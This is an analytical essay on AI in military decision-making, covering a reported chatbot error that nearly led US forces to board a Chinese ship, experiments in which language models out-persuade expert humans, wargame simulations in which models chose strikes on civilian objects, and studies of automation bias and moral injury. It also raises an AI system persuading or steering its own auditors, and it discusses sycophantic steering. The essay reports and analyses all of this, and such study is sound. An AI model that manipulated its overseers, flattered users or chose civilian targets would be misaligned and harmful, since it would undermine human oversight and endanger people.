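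The analyst had the best chance of catching the mistake, but how good a chance depends on how the chatbot got the classified intercepts, and published accounts differ on this. In most of them, the chatbot itself drew on the intercepts, so the analyst may never have read the evidence behind the answer. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the intercepts and the public information into the chatbot. In that case, the analyst had everything needed to check the conclusion, and either did not check it or did not see the error.

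Turning the answer into a report also hid what the question was and that a machine had written the answer, both of which are visible in a chat window. The commanders received a document that The Maritime Executive describes as "formatted like any other", and they could hardly allow for a chatbot's unreliability if they did not know that anyone had used one. Officers who called another headquarters to confirm the claim might have heard it repeated from the same report. The boarding teams had even less reason to ask how anyone knew what was on board, since they were preparing to carry out an order.

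Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the commanders seem to have made a different mistake. They trusted what they took to be a colleague's work, so a warning about trusting machines would not have helped them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of where the data came from.

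Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating adds that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. It is also unclear what checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew about the mistake. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either.

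The most important missing detail is what the ship was carrying. Several outlets call the error a hallucination, the usual term for something a model has made up. That term fits if the cargo was rice, but if it was industrial parts that also have nuclear uses, the chatbot misread ambiguous evidence, as a hurried human might have.

People checked the evidence and stopped the operation in time. That is only partly reassuring, because the check came very late and a plan to board a Chinese ship is likely to attract more scrutiny than a plan to bomb a lorry in the desert. CNN's sources also said that the incident was not the only one of its kind. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary of the CNN report, some veteran officials say that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and several sources say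 that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. One source said, in the wording given by BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." There is no single set of rules for verifying what the tools produce.

### Experiments on persuasion

The ship report did its damage without anyone having to win an argument, but there is now strong evidence from civilians that language models can also change the minds of people who disagree with them. The most thorough study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". It cites earlier work in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences, talked people into and out of conspiracy theories, and changed their moral views.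 Those studies did not settle whether AI could out-persuade people who are skilled at persuasion.

The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

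| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; chose the issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
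| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers could win £1,000. The coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, did not significantly improve their results. Among people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

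The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These correlations between groups do not prove that the claims did the persuading, but the experiment with the limited AI supports that explanation.

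Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

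Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

### From donors to officers

Trained officers should be harder to persuade in some respects. People's views on a British policy depend partly on their values, whereas what a ship is carrying is a matter of fact, and an officer can ask to see the manifest. Officers also answer for the consequences of their decisions, while participants risked at most a pound. Expertise may help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew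 more. But these figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show that knowledgeable people resisted persuasion altogether.

The models in the experiments also had instructions to persuade, which an analyst's chatbot presumably would not have. The participants talked with the models, whereas a commander may read a finished report without ever using the model that wrote it.

Other differences make officers more vulnerable. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were talking to strangers, but an officer receives claims through an organisation he trusts. He may also be in a hurry. At a minute per claim, a summary with 37 factual claims would take 37 minutes to check, and the analyst in Airwars' story had three. The effect fades within months, but that is too slow to matter if the strike is this afternoon. Even a prominent notice that AI wrote the summary might not be enough, since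 Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The findings on claims probably apply best to military use. They suggest that a summary full of specific detail can convince a reader without being more accurate, and that the reader may not notice the difference. They don't show how often officers would approve a strike they should have refused, and a decision about a £1 donation is a poor guide to that.

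### What models recommend in simulated wars

A model that argues persuasively is more dangerous if its advice is bad. Drinkall tested what three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, would attack in simulated crises. The models played nations over several turns and chose actions from a fixed set. Drinkall ran 90 simulations set in three regions, counted how often the models attacked civilian objects, and scored how much civilian harm they accepted, using a measure adapted from military doctrine.

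All three models violated the principle of distinction by targeting civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, almost four times as many as Gemini-2.5, which chose 0.90. The average harm score was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Harm scores rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

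Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The study supports him, because models facing the same kind of crisis behaved very differently. An officer at headquarters would probably not know how the model that drafted his options differs from others. The models also accepted more harm over time, but this is harder to interpret because human planners might do the same as a war gets worse, and the study did not compare models with people. The increase does suggest that testing a model with a single question could make it look safer than it is.

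The study does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and all three models are old by late-2026 standards. The models also acted on their own choices, whereas a person can reject an adviser's proposals. A lawyer would presumably reject a plan to bomb a hospital, but would find it harder to reject a plan to bomb a power station that supplies both a barracks and a hospital, particularly if it came with a fluent paragraph on military necessity.

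### Error and learned steering

A language model can mislead an analyst by mistake, when gaps in its data or faulty inferences lead it to a false answer. It can also learn to steer its users if training rewards certain ways of influencing people. Whether such steering counts as manipulation if nobody intended it depends on the definition. It matters more to the analyst that learned steering pushes towards whatever the training rewarded, whereas errors may go in any direction.

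Sycophancy is a form of learned steering that is hard for users to notice, because it pushes them towards what they already believe. The models in the persuasion experiments, by contrast, tried to change people's minds because the researchers had told them to. Their success shows that models can steer people, but not that they would do so without instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people responsible for auditing it.

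A single false answer can't show which kind of problem caused it. An investigator would have to give the model the same documents many times while varying the question and what the user seems to want. If the answer changes to suit the user, the model has probably learned to tell users what they want to hear. If the model makes the same mistake for everyone, ordinary error is more likely.

Neither the Chinese ship case nor Drinkall's simulations provide evidence of learned steering in military use. CNN's sources describe a misidentified cargo, which is consistent with ordinary error. The analyst's question may have hinted at a nuclear cargo and the chatbot may have followed that hint, but the question's wording is not public. Drinkall's models chose civilian targets, but they had no human user to influence.

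Learned steering is worth suspecting in military models because they have much in common with civilian ones. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, they have probably inherited the commercial models' tendency to agree with their users. That is a good reason to test them for this tendency, but it does not show that any of them has steered an officer towards a target.

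## Experiments on whether operators follow the machine

A false label or a one-sided summary does no harm if the operator ignores it. Researchers have used simplified targeting decisions to measure how often people follow such advice, and the results conflict. American students and internet users usually gave way when a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random. Labels on a video made no measurable difference to when Australian cadets opened fire. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from a human officer. An army needs to know which result to expect, because teaching operators to doubt the machine may reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

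### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants fly a simulated armed drone over twelve sites. At each site, eight aerial photographs flashed up for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory which mark it had carried, rated their confidence in the answer and then heard a robot's opinion. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

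The robot agreed with half of the participants' answers and contradicted the rest, whether or not they were right, so its opinion was no help in finding the right answer. Participants did not know this, though the robot had told them it could make mistakes, and they never learned which of their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

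| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed, as measured | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed, by the formula below | 46% | 45% |
| Right over all trials, estimated | 63% | 53% |

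UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), reports that first choices were right about 70% of the time and that final choices "fell to about 50%". The accuracy figures in the research article cover only the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed, though the announcement reads as if the drop applied to all of them. When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time, so their accuracy hardly changed. Over all trials, accuracy fell to roughly 63% and 53% in the two experiments, assuming that first choices were equally accurate whether the robot agreed or disagreed.

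Much of the fall is simple arithmetic. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the robot contradicts her at random. If she keeps her answer, she is still right 70% of the time. If she switches, she is right only 30% of the time, because switching helps only when she was wrong. If she switches in a share *s* of these cases, and is as likely to switch when right as when wrong, her accuracy is

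0.7 × (1 − *s*) + 0.3 × *s* = 0.7 − 0.4*s*.

If an operator starts out right 70% of the time, switching her answer half the time lowers her accuracy to 50%, and always switching lowers it to 30%. For an operator who starts out right with probability *p* and switches with probability *s*, accuracy is *p* − (2*p* − 1)*s*.

Participants in the first experiment did better than the formula predicts because they switched more often when they had been wrong. Those in the second experiment had the same tendency, which should have kept their accuracy above 45%, but it was measured at 41%. The published averages do not explain the discrepancy.

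Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, which is right in the sense that random advice deserves no weight, but participants had little chance to find out that the advice was random. A robot that was right 90% of the time would agree with a person who was right 70% of the time in about eight of the twelve trials (66%). The random robot agreed in about six, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Those who switched their answer had also started out less confident, at about 50 points out of 100, than those who kept it, at about 66. When the robot happened to agree, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement carried no information.

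The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their answer in 68% of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed, and in 65% when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. The finding is therefore more relevant to targeting software, which usually doesn't look human. Participants were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so operators may be more likely to follow bad advice when it tells them to hold fire than when it tells them to kill.

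The experiments tested memory under a military cover story, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real threat detection. They also did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so participants might have deferred just as readily to a person.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, compared how people respond to advice from an AI and from a human. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some of the aircraft's features obscured. In most of these rounds, they received a second opinion from an AI algorithm or a human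 analyst after answering, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and made its opinion right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice must have contradicted about half of their first answers, so they switched after at most about 46% of contradictions, a smaller share than in either robot experiment. They switched most often for a human when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for AI when the adviser was still in training.

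People with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more also know its limits.

However, switching is not in itself a bias. Participants identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose by taking advice. By the formula, a person who is right 53% of the time and switches after every random contradiction falls only to 47%. If she has heard that the software is extensively tested, following its advice is sensible.

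The same two researchers and a colleague gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in 2025. They report the results in the 2026 paper where they also doubted early accounts of decisions made within seconds in Gaza. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Matched civilians | West Point cadets |
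|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice, according to the paper's table | 23% | 14% |
| Switched after advice, according to its text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds, as the researchers counted it | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper does not explain why the switching rates in its text are about half those in its table. One guess is that the text counts only switches towards wrong advice, which would roughly halve the rates because about half of the advice was wrong. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would not fully explain the difference, because it would lower the table's figures only to about 20% and 12%. By either set of figures, cadets switched about 40% less often than civilians.

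The last two rows of the table give shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. In that half, civilians followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, which matches the researchers' statistical model. The same calculation for correct advice implies that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their answer as rejecting the advice, including cadets who were already right and whose answer the AI confirmed. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, correct advice contradicted them in only about 60 rounds, and they accepted it in perhaps half of these.

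The study is therefore good evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but weak evidence for the researchers' other conclusion, that cadets were just as averse to right advice. It also does not show that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and the civilians answered three years earlier. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, practice scores and background in AI, so something else about them must account for it.

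### Labels that made no measurable difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports the experiment that comes closest to testing an overlay. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran it at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each of 81 cadets played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared in each of twelve clips, which lasted about 20 seconds, and the cadet could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run to its end. Cadets had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent, and civilians in the area also carried weapons.

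The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one scene, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or false labels imitating those of a commercial object-recognition system. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. If so, their trust was often misplaced. Converted to probabilities, the published estimates for the sharper version of the first scene imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but they did not noticeably help.

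This null result does not prove that labels have no effect. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, but the analysis divides these among two scenes, two levels of picture quality and three label conditions, which leaves an average of about 80 in each group. In the sharper version of the first scene, the estimated effect of correct labels, compared with the average of all three conditions, is zero, with a standard error of 0.21 on the log-odds scale. If a gunner would otherwise decide correctly half the time, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 40% to about 60% once correct labels appear, and a change of ten points in either direction would matter a great deal to an army.

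Cadets did worse without labels on the blurrier version of that scene, and this is the label estimate closest to significance. It would be consistent with labels helping when the picture is poor, but the analysis contains eight estimates for labels, so one of this size could easily arise by chance.

The researchers had also told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and false labels seem to have been about as common as correct ones in this design. Ignoring labels that are wrong half the time is the right response rather than algorithm aversion, and Holbrook's participants failed to respond this way.

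### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest study of serving or trained personnel to date. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a detailed replica of a decision-support system for targeting. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when expected civilian harm was high.

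In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found participants more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limits. He also complains that legal scholars keep repeating the claim that operators defer to AI, and that this repetition may make it conventional wisdom without evidence.

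People can approve fewer strikes on a machine's advice than on a human's and still approve too many. Suppose officers who carefully reviewed ten proposed strikes would approve four. If they instead approve eight on a colleague's advice and seven on the software's, they trust the software less than the colleague but still approve three strikes too many on its advice.

The effect of added detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But they also raised approval of the software's recommendations relative to those of human officers, and the persuasion experiments with civilians found that specific detail can convince people whether or not it is accurate. To tell whether explanations improved participants' judgment or only persuaded them, researchers would have to attach equally detailed explanations to good and bad recommendations, then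 check whether participants approved only the good ones.

The experiment measures operators' own bias, so it does not refute the reports that Israeli officers rubber-stamped Lavender's targets. An officer who makes only a cursory check because his unit's rules require nothing more may have no bias of his own, since the rules already set how much to rely on the machine.

### What officers say they trust

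Surveys address a simpler question, whether officers would trust AI at all. Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and published the results through the Modern War Institute. Each officer read nine descriptions of an invented AI system and rated their trust in it from one to five. Lushenko randomly varied details such as the system's precision, purpose and degree of human supervision.

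The officers trusted AI more for intelligence work than for strikes, and their trust fell sharply when a system used lethal force on its own. They also wanted few false identifications and civilian deaths, and preferred systems whose use complied with international law. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system if no human could be held accountable for it.

A month later, nearly 500 students in an American officer-training programme answered the same survey. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed most to the mission. This is worrying if junior officers check the output. However, neither group was a representative sample, and questionnaire ratings may not predict what a tired officer would do with a long list of names to check.

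### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison can show which difference matters, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

| Study | What the person could see when deciding | Gave an answer before the advice | Information about reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | A photograph without its mark | Yes | The robot could be wrong | Switched in 58–67% of contradictions |
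| Horowitz and Kahn | An aircraft with features obscured | Yes | Extensively tested, or still in training | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice |
| West Point cadets | The same | Yes | The same | Switched in 14% of rounds with advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | The stranger and the object | No | Labels could be wrong | No significant effect |

Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for why people follow the machine. In the robot experiments, participants could no longer see the evidence when they answered, and the least confident were the most likely to switch. In the aircraft study, people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The Australian cadets could see the stranger throughout, but they were often wrong about the camera, so feeling sure may protect people from a machine's influence even when they have no good reason to be sure. If so, an operator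 who is confidently mistaken would resist correct labels as well as false ones.

A warning that the machine can err is not enough by itself to stop people from following it. Most people followed the robot despite its warning. The West Point cadets did respond to more specific information, which is sensible provided the information is true. According to the paper's text, they switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training (8.5% against 4.6%).

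Training is a plausible explanation for the difference between civilians and cadets, but its effect is hard to separate from that of skill at the task. In the nine-country survey, people who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answer on an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. A soldier who is good at recognising aircraft may resist bad advice about aircraft without being any better at resisting bad advice about a stranger's phone records. Neither group of cadets had to judge a score built from data they could not inspect.

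Time pressure is probably not necessary for overtrust, because participants in the robot experiments could take as long as they liked to answer. It may make overtrust worse, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Horowitz and Kahn gave people less time in the rounds where they also hid more of the aircraft, so the small increase in switching could come from either change.

Holbrook's participants always answered before seeing the machine's answer, yet they still changed their minds in most cases where it contradicted them. Answering first is supposed to help by giving people something to compare with the machine's answer, but it is at best a partial protection. The Australian cadets saw labels from the start and were apparently unaffected by them. Neither result shows what would have happened in the other order. Real targeting software often gives its conclusion before the operator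 has formed any view, so she may have no answer of her own to compare with it.

All four studies also made bad advice unusually common. An operator whose software is right 19 times out of 20 could work a whole shift without catching an error, and would have good reason to check less carefully the next day. An experiment with a dozen trials cannot show how that habit develops. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots in the moral loop* that research on robots' moral advice has also relied mostly on single dilemmas or brief laboratory encounters. They had 62 American cadets work with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser for three months. Studies of targeting software need to be similarly long, with errors rare enough to surprise operators.

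### The Vincennes and the Patriot

In real wars, people have both followed false information from machines and failed to use correct information from them. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain, who was already fighting Iranian gunboats, fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

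The official American inquiry concluded that stress may have played a major role, along with unconscious distortion of the data by a crew that expected an attack. The crew misread the computer, but nobody seems to have distrusted it, so this is not a clear case of algorithm aversion. The display made misreading easier because it did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and operators had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle.

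During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing two airmen, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents to a chain of human and technical failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice also favoured the automated settings, so the operators deferred to the system partly because the organisation had taught them to.

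Neither case can be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many times Patriot crews correctly overruled their system or an Aegis display prevented a mistake. Those occasions rarely lead to an inquiry. But the cases do show why a general instruction to distrust the display is a poor remedy, since it might have saved the crew of the Tornado but the display aboard the Vincennes was correct.

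## Moral judgement and blame when perception has been shaped

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the system's decision. An operator who makes decisions this way for years may stop feeling responsible for them, or get worse at making them. If she later learns she approved the killing of the wrong people, she may also feel guilty for the rest of her life, whether or not she could have known. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and some of it conflicts.

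### Feeling less responsible

Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance from responsibility that people feel when a machine stands between them and the harm. She says it arises because a screen makes the victim remote and because users come to treat the computer, without quite noticing, as the one who decided. If she is right, operators will approve strikes more readily, and feel less responsible for them, when a machine recommends them than when they have the same information without a recommendation. Cummings distinguishes the buffer from moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for how people silence their own conscience to do something reprehensible. The buffer comes from the interface or procedure and makes disengagement easier. One of her examples is a military planning tool whose help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog.

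Her evidence on remoteness comes mainly from Milgram's electric-shock experiments. She reports that the share of participants who refused to continue doubled, from 35% to 70%, when the victim was in sight instead of in another room. In Milgram's own results, 70% refused when they had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate, and about 60% refused when he was merely in the same room. Distance had a large effect either way, but no computer was recommending the shocks. As evidence that people tend to treat the computer as the decider, she cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The interviews are weak evidence that soldiers feel less responsible for a strike.

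*Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a review by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), finds that people see machine partners as sharing responsibility for bad outcomes, but still see themselves as mainly responsible when the machine is relatively simple. Whether this holds for software that writes out its own reasons is an open question.

Some results count against the buffer. In the *Black Box Warfare* experiment, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from software than one based on information from a human officer. Drone crews kill from far away and through a screen, yet they have more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of ordinary aircraft. A 2019 air force study, cited by Devitt (2022), found post-traumatic stress disorder in about 6% of pilots of remotely piloted aircraft. Devitt adds that most remote pilots suffer neither this disorder nor moral injury.

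The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* suggests that the crews are distressed because they often watch a man's daily routine and his family for a long time before they kill him, then study the aftermath in high-definition footage. An analyst who approves a name and a score sees none of this. Distance in miles may therefore matter less than how much of the person the display shows, which would also fit Milgram's results. To test directly whether the software's recommendation creates a buffer, researchers could give operators the same file with and without it and, before revealing the outcome, ask how responsible they feel. If operators felt equally responsible both times, that would be evidence against the buffer.

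The question matters for civilians because people seem to check more when they feel responsible. Cummings reports that in flight simulations, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of omission and commission.

### Losing the skill of judging

Moral deskilling is the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice, when a machine does the judging. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, bases this argument on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. A soldier learns when force is justified by making such decisions, seeing the results, and being corrected by people with better judgement. If software makes the decisions, fewer soldiers will learn to judge this. Vallor thinks this would be a loss even if the software's decisions were excellent, because an army whose members can't judge the use of force is no longer a profession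 with moral standards of its own.

Her example of software that ranks targets is an algorithm from West Point, which tended to rate a terrorist network's mid-level lieutenants as more valuable targets than its top commanders. She asks what moral skill an officer would exercise in carrying out the algorithm's choices, beyond passing them on accurately. Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem, because supervisors are only qualified to overrule a decision if they have experience making similar ones. Once the software makes nearly all of these decisions, the next generation of supervisors has nowhere to get that experience.

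One objection is that soldiers rarely have time for moral reflection anyway. Vallor replies that expertise matters most in quick judgements, because a practised person can see what is wrong with a situation without working through the rules.

The argument is plausible, but Vallor offers no measurements of soldiers. She compares them with machinists and nurses, and she says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. She also accepts that decision trees and legal templates can do the same damage without any automation. Her argument could be tested by comparing officers who have used targeting software for several years with similar officers who have not. If she is right, the first group should judge unfamiliar cases worse when working without the software.

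Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is more confident that the damage will happen. He draws on Herbert Kelman's account of how authorisation, routine and dehumanisation weaken ordinary restraints in massacres. He argues that a weapon with a good record becomes an authority, so soldiers treat its choices as already justified. The remaining human work is routine, and the dead appear as figures. But one of his main cases is American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked unidentified men because their behaviour resembled that of terrorists. People flew those drones and made the final decisions, so the strikes show that an institution can reduce people to patterns while a human is still in charge, but not what happens to judgement once a machine takes over.

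*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether deskilling is the right concept. One reason for doubt is that the concept assumes soldiers had the skill to begin with. For example, an analyst who spent her career forwarding other people's target lists may have had little practice in making moral judgements.

### Guilt after the strike

Brett Litz and colleagues define moral injury, roughly, as lasting distress from having done, or failed to prevent, what one believes was wrong (quoted in Alexander, *Conscientious Centaurs*, 2025). The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who coined the term after treating Vietnam veterans, defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. An operator whose display misled her could suffer both kinds of injury, because she approved the strike and the army gave her the display.

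The concept of moral injury predicts that an operator who learns she approved a wrongful strike may feel guilt or shame for years, even if she followed every rule. According to *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, people can see their conduct as a violation of their own moral beliefs even when it was consistent with the rules of engagement. The operator may also be angry with her superiors if she believes they knew about the fault.

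There is reasonable evidence that killing harms some soldiers in ways that danger alone does not explain. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* (2026) cites studies in which killing predicted post-traumatic stress, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems after controlling for general exposure to combat. *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* cites surveys in which about 15% of US Army veterans of Iraq and 30% of Marines reported killing a noncombatant.

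The share of soldiers who develop a moral injury is much less certain. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* reports estimates that roughly 5% to 25% of soldiers develop shame, guilt, a sense of betrayal or anger after deployment. In a Swedish study, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 veterans (26% of the sample) reported a morally challenging event, but only eight of them (1.6%, or about 0.4% of the whole sample) scored above the cutoff for moral injury. Missions differ between studies, and so do the definitions and questionnaires, which *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* says have proliferated since 2009.

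None of these figures covers people who approved strikes on software's advice. Alexander, a US Navy officer, suspects that lethal autonomous weapons will distress the people who use them, though he notes that there is little research on the question and that most of it expects the weapons either to protect users from distress or to numb them. Drawing on the philosopher Bruno Latour, he argues that a person and a tool can act as one unit, so that a Marine feels responsible for where his bullet lands although he can't steer it after firing. A commander likewise feels responsible for what his Marines do out of his sight. Alexander acknowledges that this is theory rather than data. He is writing about weapons that select targets themselves, but his argument should apply at least as strongly to an operator who pressed "approve".

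The buffer and moral injury may describe different moments, which would explain why their predictions seem to conflict. An operator could feel little when she approves a name, then a great deal when she sees a photograph of the family. If so, the buffer removes the feeling before the strike, when it could still have saved someone. The moral injury explanation would be wrong if, over the years, operators who learned that they had approved wrongful strikes were no more distressed than colleagues whose strikes were justified.

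### Whether machines could train or relieve judgement

Software could also improve moral judgement. Vallor suggests using it to point out morally important features of the battlefield, or to show soldiers how well their decisions match the standards they profess. For example, a targeting cell could review last month's approvals and find that it asked for a second source far less often on night shifts. That would be more feedback than most officers get now. Her later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), treats the effect of information technology on moral skills as ambiguous.

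Military AI might also spare soldiers from moral injury. *A Taste of Armageddon* considers whether armies are obliged to let autonomous weapons do the killing for this reason. Decision-support systems offer less relief because a person still approves the attack. They might still protect operators by preventing mistakes, since software that detects children in time can save an operator from the regret of having killed them. Filler adds in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a commander who refuses to use a tool that could reasonably reduce civilian harm does not avoid moral responsibility by refusing.

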